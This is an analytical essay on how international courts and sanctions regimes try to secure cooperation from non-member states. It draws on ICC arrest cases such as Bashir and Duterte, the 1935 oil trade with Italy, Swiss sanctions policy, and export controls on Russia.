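The Allies could stop the neutrals' oil and hold on to their money, but an international criminal court has little to give or withhold. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. It has no police, so it depends on governments to arrest its suspects. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, had 125 parties at the start of 2025, not including the United States, Russia, China or India.

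### How the court asks

Parties to the Rome Statute must carry out the International Criminal Court's arrest requests. If a party does not, article 87(7) lets the judges formally find that it failed to comply and refer the matter to the Assembly of States Parties, or to the UN Security Council if the Council referred the case to the court.

Under article 87(5) of the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court can only invite non-parties to help, on the basis of an ad hoc arrangement, an agreement or "any other appropriate basis". An ad hoc arrangement can be as narrow as the transfer of one prisoner. The court can report a non-party that breaks an arrangement it has accepted to the Assembly of States Parties or the Security Council, but not one that simply declines the invitation. The court addresses some requests to all states. In a UN recording from November 2025, its president, Tomoko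 Akane, urges "all UN member States" to help arrest its suspects.

A non-party can also take on a duty to cooperate by declaring under article 12(3) that it accepts the court's jurisdiction over certain crimes. Libya did this in May 2025 for crimes on its territory from 2011 to the end of 2027, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Key ICC Developments H1 2025*. Libya already had a duty to cooperate under Security Council Resolution 1970 of 2011, which bound the Libyan authorities but only urged other states to cooperate. Resolution 1593 had made the same distinction for Darfur. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Bureau on non-cooperation* (2025) also distinguishes states that are bound from those that are only urged, and it records no court proceedings against any non-party for failing to cooperate.

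The Council could have required all states to cooperate, as it did in 1993 when it created the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and decided that all states "shall cooperate fully". The weaker verb in the later resolutions therefore looks deliberate. The Council has also done little to enforce the duties it did impose. By late 2023 the ICC had sent the Council 16 communications about non-cooperation over Darfur and Libya, and it was still asking for active follow-up in its *Report of the Court on Cooperation* (2023).

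### Whether other treaties oblige outsiders to help

Some lawyers look for a duty to cooperate outside the courts' statutes. Zhu relied on the general promise in the Geneva Conventions to "ensure respect" for the laws of war. The Conventions also have a more specific rule on "grave breaches", such as the wilful killing or torture of people they protect. A party must search for people accused of these crimes and try them, though it may instead hand them over to another party.

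The Geneva Conventions' rule on grave breaches gives the ICC little support in obtaining suspects. It provides for handing suspects to other states, not to international courts, and it lets the host state try them itself. It also applies to wars between states, whereas the fighting in Darfur was mainly internal.

The Genocide Convention offers a better precedent. In 2007 the International Court of Justice ruled that Serbia had violated the Convention by failing to hand over Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb commander, to the Yugoslav tribunal. Serbia's duty therefore came from the Convention rather than the tribunal's own statute. But the Convention requires cooperation only from parties that have accepted the relevant court's jurisdiction. Serbia had done so, but most states outside the Rome Statute have not accepted the ICC's jurisdiction. It could be argued that UN members accepted it for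 Darfur through the Security Council's referral, which would matter because the ICC charged Sudan's president with genocide. That reading is hard to reconcile with the referral resolution, which acknowledged that states outside the Rome Statute had no obligation under it.

The argument from the UN Charter has the same difficulty, because the Security Council did not decide that non-parties had to help. A government that wants to cooperate can cite these arguments as respectable reasons for doing so, but an unwilling government can answer all of them.

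### The court's figures

The table shows the ICC's published counts of its requests, from its 2023 report and its *Report of the Court on Cooperation* (2024). Each column runs from mid-September to mid-September.

| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution requests for assistance | 478 | 519 |
| Of these, executed within the period | 184 (38%) | 204 (39%) |
| Average time to execute one | 55 days | 54 days |
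| Arrest requests | 127 | 261 |
| Of these, executed | 0 | 0 |
| Publicly known suspects at large | 16 | 26 |

Neither report separates parties from non-parties, so the figures cannot show whether non-parties cooperate less. The 39 percent figure is also too low as an estimate of how many requests eventually succeed, because a request that the prosecution sent in August and a government executed in October counts as a failure.

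The 519 requests also include 190 notifications of missions, in which the prosecution tells a government that its staff are coming. The execution rate for the other 329 requests, which required real work, could therefore be anywhere from 4 percent (14 requests), if all the notifications were counted as executed, to 62 percent (204 requests), if none were.

The zero success rate for arrest requests overstates how often states failed to cooperate, because the court sends requests to every state that a suspect seems likely to visit, and many suspects never go. Since each suspect can be in only one country at a time, arresting all 26 publicly known suspects would have fulfilled only about 10 percent of the 261 requests. Still, nobody arrested any of the 26, and the court calls the failure to carry out its warrants a major strategic risk.

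The ICC's *Report on the activities of the International Criminal Court* (2025) covers the following year but gives no execution rates. It reports 478 prosecution requests plus 133 notifications, the same numbers as in 2022–23, which may be a copying error. It lists outstanding warrants against 34 people. TRT Haber's *UCM Savcılığı*, a Turkish account of the prosecution's 2026 annual report, also gives 34.

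### When a legal duty fails too

Parties to the statute have ignored arrest requests as well. Mongolia did not arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in September 2024, although the court wanted him over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Hungary did not arrest Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, when he visited from 3 to 6 April 2025. The judges found that both countries had failed in their duty to make the arrests.

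Italy came closer to complying. On 19 January 2025 its police arrested Osama Elmasry Njeem, a Libyan official whom the court accused of crimes in Tripoli's prisons. Two days later Italy released him and sent him home. It cited problems with the warrant's wording and a competing extradition request, but the judges held that Italy should have consulted the court about them, according to Courtroom Mail's *Referral by the Presidency of the International Criminal Court of Italy's non-compliance*.

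None of this brought much penalty. The Assembly's executive committee, the Bureau, invited a Hungarian representative to a meeting in September 2025, heard him repeat his government's position and took note of it. It invited Italy and Tajikistan to similar meetings in 2026. Tajikistan had received Putin in October 2025 despite a letter from the Assembly's president reminding it of its obligations. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) reports that Tajikistan later failed to arrest him a second time and gave notice on 20 November 2026 that it was leaving the court.

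In the earlier inequality, a legal duty should increase the expected penalty for refusing. For Mongolia and Italy, it added little, while the harm from offending Russia or Libya was large. Mongolia lies between Russia and China and gets most of its fuel from Russia, and Italy wants Libyan help in stopping migrant boats.

Germany, by contrast, arrested another Libyan, Khaled El Hishri, in July 2025 and later surrendered him to the court. He was a former senior official at Tripoli's Mitiga prison. The Geneva International Centre for Justice's *Resilient Justice* calls this the first surrender of a suspect since the Council referred Libya to the court in 2011. The decision was probably easier for Germany because it had less to fear from Libya than Italy did.

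Some parties may also lack the legal means to cooperate. By 2023, fewer than half of the 123 parties had passed laws implementing their duty to do so. A party without such a law may have to improvise an arrest procedure while the suspect is in the country, just as a non-party would.

A duty to arrest can still keep a suspect away. Putin would normally have attended the August 2023 summit in South Africa, a party to the statute, in person, but he took part by video instead. The court's statistics do not capture results like this.

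### Charles Taylor in Ghana and Nigeria

The UN and Sierra Leone created the Special Court for Sierra Leone by agreement in 2002. The court accused Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, of supporting rebels who murdered and mutilated civilians in Sierra Leone's civil war. The agreement did not bind any other state, and two West African governments had to decide what to do about Taylor before the ICC had tried anyone.

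The prosecutor, David Crane, made the indictment public on 4 June 2003, when Taylor was in Ghana for talks on ending Liberia's own war. The court had given Ghana only hours to decide, and Ghana let him fly home. Its officials said they had not received the papers in time. Ghana also had a strong reason not to act, because arresting a guest at peace talks would have embarrassed the hosts and might have wrecked the negotiations.

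That August, Taylor resigned and accepted asylum in Nigeria under a deal that helped end the war. Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, could not easily go back on the offer without discouraging other leaders from accepting exile. He said he would give Taylor up only if an elected Liberian government asked.

Ellen Johnson Sirleaf won Liberia's election in late 2005 and made that request in March 2006. On 25 March Nigeria announced that Liberia was free to collect Taylor. He disappeared from his villa, and on 29 March Nigerian officers caught him near the border with Cameroon. They sent him to Liberia, and UN peacekeepers took him from there to Sierra Leone the same day. The court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

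American pressure seems to have mattered a great deal. Obasanjo was in Washington that week to see President George W. Bush, and after Taylor disappeared, the White House would not confirm the meeting. It took place on the day Taylor was captured. Sirleaf's request gave Obasanjo a way to surrender Taylor without openly breaking his word, much as SKF had wanted a threatening letter before it stopped its exports. The court's own request had achieved nothing in Nigeria for nearly three years.

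### Omar al-Bashir's travels

The ICC issued warrants for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009 and 2010 over atrocities in Darfur. Sudan was not a party to the court's statute, but UN Security Council Resolution 1593 obliged it to cooperate. When the judges learned that al-Bashir planned to visit another non-party, they invited that state to arrest him and surrender him to the court.

In September 2013, Omar al-Bashir wanted to attend the UN General Assembly in New York and had applied for a visa. Judges at the International Criminal Court invited the United States to arrest him if he came, but he did not make the trip. In October the judges sent similar invitations to Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia. He visited both countries in the following years, along with Egypt, China and Russia, and none of them arrested him.

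The African Union, however, told its members in 2009 not to cooperate in Bashir's arrest. African leaders objected to the prosecution of a serving president and had asked the Security Council to suspend the case. Ethiopia, which hosts the Union's headquarters, would have had to defy its neighbours to arrest him at the request of a court it had never joined.

Parties to the Rome Statute also failed to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. Chad, Kenya and Jordan all received him. When he attended a summit in Johannesburg in June 2015, a South African court ordered the government to keep him in the country, but he flew out from a military base while the case was being heard. Some parties argued that a serving head of state had immunity. The ICC's appeals judges rejected that argument in Jordan's case in 2019, after all these visits had taken place.

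Malawi is the exception. It let Bashir in during 2011, but its next president, Joyce Banda, refused to host him at an African Union summit in 2012, and the Union moved the summit to Ethiopia. Banda was trying to win back foreign aid that Malawi badly needed, and she spoke of the economic consequences of a visit. Keeping Bashir out was also a much smaller step than arresting him.

The army overthrew Bashir in April 2019 and imprisoned him, so arresting him was no longer a problem. In August 2021 Sudan's foreign minister announced that the cabinet had decided to hand over the officials the ICC wanted, but the military seized full power that October and the handover did not happen. His warrants are still outstanding.

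### Bosco Ntaganda at the American embassy

In 2006 the ICC issued its first warrant for Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia commander, for using child soldiers. Congo was a party to the court's statute, so it had a duty to arrest him, but in 2009 it made him a general as part of a peace deal, and he lived openly in the eastern city of Goma. In 2012 he deserted and joined the M23 rebellion, which UN investigators said neighbouring Rwanda was supporting.

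By March 2013 Bosco Ntaganda's faction had lost to another part of the M23, and he had fled to Rwanda. On 18 March he walked into the US embassy in Kigali and asked to be sent to the International Criminal Court in The Hague. Neither the United States nor Rwanda belonged to the court. The Americans could protect him inside the embassy, but they needed Rwanda to let him reach the airport. Rwanda agreed, and he was in The Hague by 22 March. The court convicted him in 2019 and sentenced him to 30 years.

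Two non-parties, the United States and Rwanda, had therefore got Ntaganda to the court within days, after a party had avoided handing him over for seven years. Their task was easier because he had given himself up, probably to save his life. Both governments also had their own reasons to cooperate. Congress had restricted American help for the ICC in 2002, but with an exception for bringing foreigners accused of war crimes to justice. Several donors had suspended aid to Rwanda over the M23, and blocking the transfer would have strengthened the case against Rwanda. The Rwandan government let Ntaganda go even though he might have testified about its part in the war, which suggests that outside pressure had some effect.

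American cooperation with the International Criminal Court depended on who the suspect was. On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the whole court, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio said were meant to protect Americans from investigation and prosecution. The government authorised some transactions for six months so that the court's member states could propose a solution. Human Rights Watch describes this as an ultimatum that would let Washington decide whom the court may prosecute.

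### Rodrigo Duterte and duties after withdrawal

The Philippines was a party to the Rome Statute in 2016, when its president, Rodrigo Duterte, began an anti-drug campaign in which police and unidentified gunmen killed thousands of people. In February 2018 the ICC prosecutor opened a preliminary examination, the stage at which the prosecution considers whether to investigate. Duterte gave notice of withdrawal the next month, and the withdrawal took effect on 17 March 2019. The judges authorised a full investigation only in 2021.

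International Criminal Court (ICC) judges issued a secret warrant for Rodrigo Duterte on 7 March 2025. Four days later, Philippine police arrested him when he arrived in Manila and put him on a plane to the Netherlands the same day. His trial opened on 30 November 2026, and he pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors say that his squads murdered as many as 30,000 people, according to HeadTopics' *Rodrigo Duterte ICC trial opens in The Hague*.

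Article 127(2) of the statute determines whether the Philippines still had a duty to cooperate with the court. A state that withdraws must still cooperate in investigations and proceedings that began before its withdrawal took effect, if it had a duty to cooperate in them. The article also lets the court continue with any "matter" it was already considering. A preliminary examination fits the word "matter" more easily than "investigation". The court could therefore keep its jurisdiction over the killings even if the Philippines no longer had a duty to arrest anyone. Justice in Conflict's *Rodrigo Duterte’s “Drug War” Lands Him in The Hague* (2025) listed both issues as open the day after Duterte's arrest.

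The ICC's appeals judges confirmed the court's jurisdiction on 22 April 2026 in *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026). According to JURIST's *ICC confirms jurisdiction in Philippines ex-president Duterte case* (2026), they accepted that a state must normally be a party when the court exercises its jurisdiction, but they read that rule together with article 127(2) and thought any other result would defeat the statute's aim of ending impunity. Opinio Juris' *A Not So Clean Break* (2026) reports that the judges were divided and reads the majority's decision as also addressing the obligations that survive withdrawal.

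*Why Duterte's ICC arrest is illegal under PH and international law*, an opinion article, argues that a former party has no duty to arrest people. This has some force, because the court had not asked for anyone's arrest before March 2019, so it is hard to say that this obligation arose while the Philippines was a member. But the argument would let any leader escape by withdrawing from the court as soon as the prosecutor took an interest, which is roughly what Duterte tried to do.

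In practice, the government relied mostly on its own law. Republic Act 9851, a Philippine statute on war crimes and crimes against humanity, allows the authorities to surrender a suspect to an international court. In the Daily Tribune's *DOJ keeps ICC door open as Bato fights arrest warrant* (2026), a justice department spokesman said "we may surrender" such a person, which describes a permission rather than a duty. The government surrendered Duterte a year before the appeals ruling, so the ruling cannot explain its decision.

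The same government has had much more trouble with Ronald dela Rosa, the senator who ran the police during the drug campaign. He went into hiding after news of a possible warrant broke in late 2025 and reappeared at the Senate in May 2026. He took refuge there when the ICC made the warrant public, then slipped out after a night of gunfire. BusinessWorld's *Philippine Supreme Court junks bid to block transfer of senator to ICC* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court refused by 9 votes to 5 on 20 May to block his arrest. *Senator Bato Dela Rosa Urges Supreme Court to Block ICC Arrest* (Murcia, 2026) reports that in late October he was still asking the Supreme Court to stop the arrest and complaining of a bounty of 50 million pesos on him.

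Duterte had no time to hide or to get a ruling from a Philippine court. Dela Rosa had six months' warning, and the justice department said at first that it would wait for the Supreme Court unless he tried to flee abroad. A requester that can keep its request secret and find a government ready to act at once has a considerable advantage, but acting that quickly meant that Duterte had no hearing before a Philippine judge. Dela Rosa's lawyers say that the constitution requires one, and the Supreme Court has not yet ruled on this.

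The question of which duties a state keeps after leaving the ICC will come up again. Seven countries decided to withdraw in the year to November 2026: Niger, Burkina Faso, Mali, Venezuela, Chad, Naoero (Nauru) and Tajikistan. Akane told the UN that month that leaving does not release a state from obligations that arose while it was a member, according to Yeni Şafak's *ICC chief says US sanctions seek to 'obstruct course of justice'*. These governments will probably read the rule more narrowly than she does.

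### Whether governments cooperate to remove rivals

In *Who Pursues the Perpetrators?* (2017), the political scientists Courtney Hillebrecht and Scott Straus find that governments cooperate with the ICC when doing so removes their domestic rivals, an explanation that depends very little on law.

Duterte's surrender to the ICC suggests that cooperation can depend on domestic politics. His family had helped Ferdinand Marcos Jr. win the presidency in 2022, with Duterte's daughter Sara as vice president. While the alliance lasted, Marcos refused to work with the ICC's investigation. By early 2025 the families were enemies, and the lower house of Congress had impeached Sara Duterte a month before her father's arrest. The law had not changed. The comparison is imperfect because the court had not asked Marcos to arrest Duterte while they were allies, and refusing to help investigators is easier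 than ignoring a warrant.

Ivory Coast had accepted the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction but had not joined the court when Alassane Ouattara became president in 2011, after a short war with his predecessor, Laurent Gbagbo. Ouattara sent Gbagbo to The Hague that November. When the court also asked for Gbagbo's wife, Simone, Ouattara refused and had her tried at home. His most dangerous opponent was already gone, and further transfers might have drawn attention to crimes by his own forces.

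The other cases are less tidy:

| Suspect and state | Duty to surrender | Domestic rival of the government? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor, Ghana 2003 | None | No | Refusal |
| Taylor, Nigeria 2006 | None | No | Execution after nearly three years |
| Gbagbo, Ivory Coast 2011 | Yes, by its own declaration | Yes | Full execution |
| Ntaganda, Rwanda 2013 | None | No, but he had lost his usefulness | Full execution |
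| Bashir, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia from 2013 | None | No | Refusal |
| Bashir, Sudan from 2019 | Yes, through the Security Council | Yes, but already in prison | Assurance only |
| Duterte, Philippines 2025 | Disputed | Yes | Full execution |
| Dela Rosa, Philippines 2026 | Disputed | An ally of the rival family | No arrest by late October |

Rivalry does not explain why Nigeria gave up Charles Taylor, and American pressure is a better explanation. Taylor threatened Ellen Johnson Sirleaf's government in Liberia, so rivalry can explain her request, but he was no threat to Olusegun Obasanjo in Nigeria. Rivalry also explains Rwanda's case poorly, since Bosco Ntaganda was a former associate who had become a burden.

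Sudan suggests that the theory holds only when a rival is still dangerous and cannot incriminate the government that surrenders him. The generals who overthrew Bashir already had him in prison, so sending him to The Hague would have removed no further threat. They had also served under him during the war in Darfur, and he could have testified against them.

Every suspect whom a state surrendered had already lost power, and nobody arrested a serving head of state. This simpler pattern fits the table at least as well. Arresting a serving leader invites retaliation from his government, but a former leader may have few allies left. Rivalry then helps explain why some governments are eager to hand over a fallen leader, as in Manila, while others need outside pressure. Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations firmly. The court also chooses its cases, and prosecutors have reason to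 prefer those in which a government will help them, so its successes will tend to make rivalry look more important than it is.

The court can't create these conditions. The host benefits from the surrender itself because it gets rid of a rival, and the court has no way to increase that benefit. It can wait, however, because its warrants stay in force until the judges withdraw them, and a government that refuses this year may have a different president or a different enemy a few years later. Waiting worked against Taylor after three years and against Ntaganda after seven, but Bashir's first warrant is now more than 17 years old.

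## Sanctions that need help from states outside the organisation

An embargo has to work while the target still needs the goods, whereas an arrest warrant can still be carried out years later if a government becomes willing. One large seller outside the embargo can also replace many sellers inside it. Governments that impose sanctions therefore ask outsiders to join, or at least not to take over the trade that others have given up. The United States in 1935, Switzerland in 1967 and Kazakhstan in 2023 all accepted some version of the second request without joining the sanctions.

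### American oil for Italy, 1935–1936

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, and the League of Nations' sanctions took effect on 18 November. Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy* describes bans on arms sales, on loans, on imports from Italy and on the export of certain war materials. The last ban did not cover oil, coal or steel. A list in Hansard (1935) names eight countries outside the League: Brazil, Costa Rica, Egypt, Germany, Iceland, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United States. Of these, only Egypt joined the sanctions.

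American diplomats headed off a formal League invitation for the United States to join its sanctions committee. In *The Secretary of State to the United States Delegation at Geneva*, dated 9 October, Hull (1935) called such an invitation unnecessary and, at that time, inadvisable. In *The Minister in Switzerland (Wilson) to the Secretary of State*, Wilson reported that Joseph Avenol, the League's secretary-general, would not allow an invitation unless Washington had indicated that it would be welcome. Pierre Laval, then French premier, and Anthony Eden, for Britain, also agreed to oppose one.

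Ten days later the committee's chairman drafted an appeal that left each non-member to decide by its "conscience" how far to cooperate. According to Wilson, the members thought the appeal's implications too important to discuss so late in the evening, and the chairman withdrew it. The League instead sent non-members a communication about its decisions. *Adherence to Sanctions* (New Zealand Herald, 1935) reported that only the United States had replied by 31 October. Egypt told the League separately that it would take part. In the American reply, Hull expressed sympathy with other nations' efforts to shorten the war but promised no joint action.

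Hull preferred to discourage the trade on his own authority. American law banned arms sales to both sides but not sales of raw materials. In the U.S. Department of State's *Statement by the Secretary of State, November 15, 1935* (1935), he called oil, copper, trucks, tractors, scrap iron and scrap steel essential war materials and said the growing trade in them was "directly contrary to the policy of this Government". Historians call this the "moral embargo" because exporters who ignored it broke no law.

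When Italy objected, Hull could deny coordinating with the League because the United States had not accepted an invitation from it. A week after his statement, the Italian ambassador complained that such restrictions would hurt only Italy and would amount to a "sanction" and an unfriendly act. In the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State* (1935), Hull records replying that his government had no agreement with Geneva, London or Paris and was simply staying neutral.

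The exporters took little notice. Hansard's *Italy and Abyssinia* gives monthly American oil exports to Italy and to Italian Africa, which add up as follows:

| Month | 1934 (barrels) | 1935 (barrels) |
|---|---|---|
| August | 54,471 | 265,087 |
| September | 102,462 | 169,284 |
| October | 21,486 | 527,553 |
| November | 94,018 | 708,018 |
| December | 75,698 | 1,059,914 |
| Total | 348,135 | 2,729,856 |

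American oil exports to Italy over the five months were almost eight times those of the year before, and they rose by half between November and December, just after Hull's appeal. The League's oil experts put Italy's 1935 consumption at 3.5 million tons. At about 7.3 barrels to the ton, the December shipments would have covered roughly half of an average month's use, compared with about 3 percent in late 1934.

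Exports did fall later. Hansard (1936) gives 170,655 barrels for March 1936, more than 80 percent below December but still over twice the monthly average for late 1934. Official pressure may have contributed. A press report, *American Trade with Italy*, described a policy of pressing exporters whenever shipments looked excessive by normal standards. But Italy had had months to fill its storage tanks, so the fall is weak evidence that the appeal worked.

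The companies had good reason to keep selling. Oil prices in Italy rose 41 percent between June and November 1935, according to Ristuccia's figures, partly because buyers expected an embargo. The Ashburton Guardian's *American Exports to Italy* (1935) reported in October that American oil interests had declined to join foreign producers in cutting off Italy, on the grounds that petroleum was not on the president's embargo list. A legal ban would have removed that excuse and kept firms that stopped selling from losing customers to rivals.

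The League briefly considered penalising non-members that profited from the sanctions. According to the United Press Association's *Powers Unite*, a subcommittee proposed that members cut their imports from these countries in proportion to their profit. Eden and the Swedish delegate supported the idea, but the committee dropped it. It would have led to a trade dispute with the United States, which the members could hardly risk.

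The League and the United States then each had a reason to wait for the other. *The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State* summarises the experts' report of February 1936. The experts found that an oil embargo would be effective if the United States held its exports to the level normal before 1935. Without that limit, an embargo would only make oil harder and more expensive for Italy to buy. Hull had told the Italian ambassador that nobody in Washington knew what the League would do about oil. Eden proposed an oil embargo in March, but opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked it. In July, after Italy had won, the League decided to end all sanctions.

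Ristuccia agrees with the experts that everything depended on the United States, and specifically on what it chose to call normal. He offers as a personal opinion that Britain and France could have won American cooperation if they had wanted it. It is also doubtful that an embargo begun that winter would have stopped the Italian army. Italy had at least 700,000 tons of oil in stock by December, and its forces in Africa were using 20,000 to 30,000 tons a month. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that an oil embargo would have forced him to retreat within a week, but that remark comes second-hand from Hitler's interpreter.

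A coal embargo would have failed because Germany, another non-member, supplied Italy with about 4.7 million tons between November and June, or 43 percent of what Ristuccia estimates Italy would normally have needed. Brazil also stayed out of the sanctions. TIME's *Brazil Sky Outsider* attributed this to Brazil's roughly 550,000 Italian immigrants and its resentment that the League had refused it a permanent Council seat. Meanwhile, Brazilian businessmen were offering Italy meat and coffee for cash.

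### Swiss trade with Rhodesia

As a member of the League of Nations, Switzerland did not have to take part in military sanctions but did have to apply economic ones. In 1938 it stopped taking part in economic sanctions too, and after 1945 it stayed out of the UN. In a 1967 letter, it refused to accept the sanctions on Rhodesia as an obligation but did not say what would happen to Swiss trade.

*Protokoll der Botschafterkonferenz 1969* (Diplomatic Documents of Switzerland, 2012), the minutes of a 1969 meeting of Swiss ambassadors, describes how Switzerland responded to the sanctions on Rhodesia. The government recognised no legal duty, but it decided that Switzerland should not become a way around the sanctions. It limited imports from Rhodesia to the *courant normal*, or normal flow of trade, and from February 1967 it set annual quotas at the average for 1964 to 1966. Exports needed no licence,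 but officials checked them every month.

At first the policy seemed to be failing. In Hansard's *Rhodesia Swiss Imports and Exports*, a member of Parliament in London asked about a 70 percent rise in Swiss imports from Rhodesia in the first four months of 1967, and in Hansard (1967) he asked about a 47 percent rise over the first seven months. The increase may have shrunk because an annual quota lets importers buy early in the year. The base period also made the quota generous, because nearly two thirds of it came before the UN first called for voluntary sanctions in November 1965.

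The quotas had more effect in 1968. Imports fell by 26 percent, from 3,367 tonnes in 1967 to 2,477, although their value fell by only 11.5 percent. Swiss officials mainly credited tobacco and meat importers, who had kept to an informal agreement with the government. But exports rose from 8.4 million to 10.8 million francs. The officials blamed the rise on a single delivery of chemicals through South Africa, and one of them called the delivery a regrettable accident.

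The quotas also did not cover goods that Swiss companies traded without bringing them into Switzerland. One company, Nitrex, had sold fertiliser to Rhodesia this way, and the Algerian delegation raised the affair at the UN. One ambassador suggested lowering the "normal" level to a symbolic 100 francs, which would have amounted to an embargo. His colleagues did not adopt the idea, but it shows how freely the government could interpret "normal".

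The UN's request carried no penalty for refusal. Britain, the country with most at stake, accepted that Switzerland had no obligation to comply and said only that it was in contact with the Swiss. African governments reacted more mildly than Bern had expected, though Switzerland's observer at the UN warned that the policy could damage the country's reputation in the Third World. The Swiss response was partial execution on the four grades of outcome. It kept Switzerland from profiting much from other countries' sanctions but did little to reduce Rhodesia's existing sales to Switzerland.

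UN members, which had a binding duty to apply the sanctions on Rhodesia, did not always comply better than non-members. Of the 72 governments that had replied to the UN by March 1967, only Switzerland said outright that it could not comply on principle (Hansard 1967). But Swiss embassies reported that some European governments formally accepted the sanctions and evaded them in practice. The largest leaks ran through South Africa and Portuguese Mozambique, although South Africa and Portugal were both UN members. In 1971 the US Congress passed a law allowing American companies to import Rhodesian chrome.

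### Switzerland and Iraq in 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and on 6 August the Security Council adopted Resolution 661, an almost total trade embargo. It called on all states, including non-members, to comply. Switzerland was still outside the UN, but on 7 August it decided to apply the sanctions, again "autonomously", meaning by its own decision and without accepting a duty to do so. Swissinfo calls the decision a significant change in Switzerland's interpretation of neutrality. This time Switzerland did not exempt a normal flow of trade.

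The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *White Paper on Neutrality* (1993) sets out the government's reasoning. The law of neutrality forbids a neutral state to supply troops or arms to a belligerent or to let armies use its territory, but it doesn't require the state to keep trading with both sides. Switzerland's strict policy during the Cold War had therefore been a political choice, and the end of the Cold War allowed a different one. The paper also distinguishes a war between rival states from collective measures against a country that has broken the peace, and concludes that a state can join such measures and remain neutral.

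The legal argument is convincing, but it can't explain the change because it was equally available in 1967. The cost can't explain it either. Caretti, in *La première guerre du Golfe persique*, reports a minister's assurance that Swiss trade with Iraq and Kuwait was fairly small, with about 200 firms affected, but trade with Rhodesia had been small too. The Security Council was also no more united over Iraq than over Rhodesia. It had adopted the total embargo on Rhodesia unanimously in 1968, while Cuba and Yemen abstained on Iraq.

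Switzerland's position in Europe had changed. During the Cold War, a neutral that joined one set of UN sanctions might have found it hard to refuse the next, which could have set it against one of the two blocs. By 1990 that danger had largely gone, and Switzerland had more to lose by staying apart. *Swiss Foreign Policy 1990*, from Diplomatic Documents of Switzerland, quotes a warning, made during talks on closer ties with the European Community, that the alternative was "colossal isolation". In the earlier inequality, the harm from offending the other side had fallen and the benefit of cooperating had risen, without anyone making a threat.

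Business interests could still outweigh such arguments. A study for the Swiss National Science Foundation found that Switzerland's foreign policy principles would have allowed it to match its main trading partners' sanctions against apartheid South Africa. The government did not do so. Swiss companies had much more to lose in South Africa than in Rhodesia or Iraq.

Switzerland's decision to apply sanctions to Iraq also came under pressure because Iraq was holding Swiss citizens hostage. The record of the Swiss Parliament (1990) includes a question from November on whether the government would keep the sanctions despite this. JTA's *Swiss Firms May Have Sold Lethal Chemicals to Iraq* reported allegations in the Swiss Senate that at least 11 firms had broken the arms embargo, and noted that Switzerland had closed its airspace to allied aircraft. The government had therefore accepted the whole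 trade embargo while staying militarily neutral, but it is less certain how fully Swiss firms complied.

### Battlefield goods for Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its veto ruled out Security Council sanctions, so the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and several partners restricted exports to Russia on their own authority. Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions within a week. Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan and China did not join, and Western goods soon reached Russia through them.

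Kazakhstan's exports of advanced chips to Russia rose about 300-fold, from roughly $12,000 in 2021 to $3.7 million in 2022, but this was still a tiny part of what Russia needed. Kazakhstan was a convenient route mainly because it belongs to a customs union with Russia, so goods cross their border without ordinary customs checks.

Western governments asked these countries to stop re-exporting a short list of goods that Russia needed for weapons, rather than to adopt the sanctions. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan drew up this Common High Priority List, which contained 50 customs codes by February 2024. The first tier consists of integrated circuits and the second of other electronic parts, such as those for radio and navigation equipment. The lower tiers include bearings, optical parts, machine tools and equipment for making and testing electronics. Many entries correspond to parts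 that Ukrainians had recovered from Russian missiles and drones.

A customs code covers a type of product, so the same code can apply to a chip for a missile and a chip for a washing machine. Customs officers can therefore use the list easily, but a rise in trade under one of its codes does not prove that the goods went into weapons.

The EU and the US sent officials to make the request in person. David O'Sullivan, whom the EU appointed as its sanctions envoy around the end of 2022, visited Turkey, the Emirates and Central Asia, among other places. Brian Nelson, a senior US Treasury official, went to the Emirates and Turkey in early 2023. Their request was limited enough for a government to accept without openly siding against Russia. But Nelson also warned businesses and banks that they could lose access to Western markets, so the visits were not a pure test of whether a request alone secures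 cooperation.

Turkey stopped the transit of sanctioned Western goods to Russia in March 2023, though it continued to reject the sanctions. Kazakhstan introduced an online system for tracking goods across its borders in April. In September its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Berlin that his country would follow the sanctions regime. The next month a Kazakh official announced a ban on exporting 106 products to Russia, but his ministry then denied that the ban existed. Kazakhstan has a very long border with Russia and exports most of its oil through Russian territory, so a quiet restriction was much safer for it than a public ban.

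Turkish trade figures suggest that the visits and the transit ban achieved little at first. In the first nine months of 2023, Turkey reported about $158 million in exports of high-priority goods to Russia and five of its neighbours, roughly three times as much as in the same months of 2022. The ban itself may explain part of the rise, if traders who could no longer send goods through Turkey in transit imported and re-exported them instead.

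### The threat to foreign banks

On 22 December 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which threatened foreign banks with secondary sanctions. These penalise firms or banks in a third country for dealing with a sanctioned target. Ordinary, or primary, sanctions apply to Americans and to transactions with an American connection, such as a dollar payment that passes through New York, and a foreign bank that breaks them can face a fine. Secondary sanctions need no such connection, so a foreign bank can lose access to the American financial system even if it has broken no American law.

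That access usually depends on a correspondent account, which a foreign bank keeps at an American bank to make dollar payments for its customers. Under the order, the Treasury could close or restrict these accounts, or freeze the foreign bank's American property, if the bank handled significant transactions involving Russia's military industry. The Treasury did not have to prove that the bank knew what the transactions were for. In June 2024 it widened its definition of that industry to cover nearly everyone it had sanctioned over the war.

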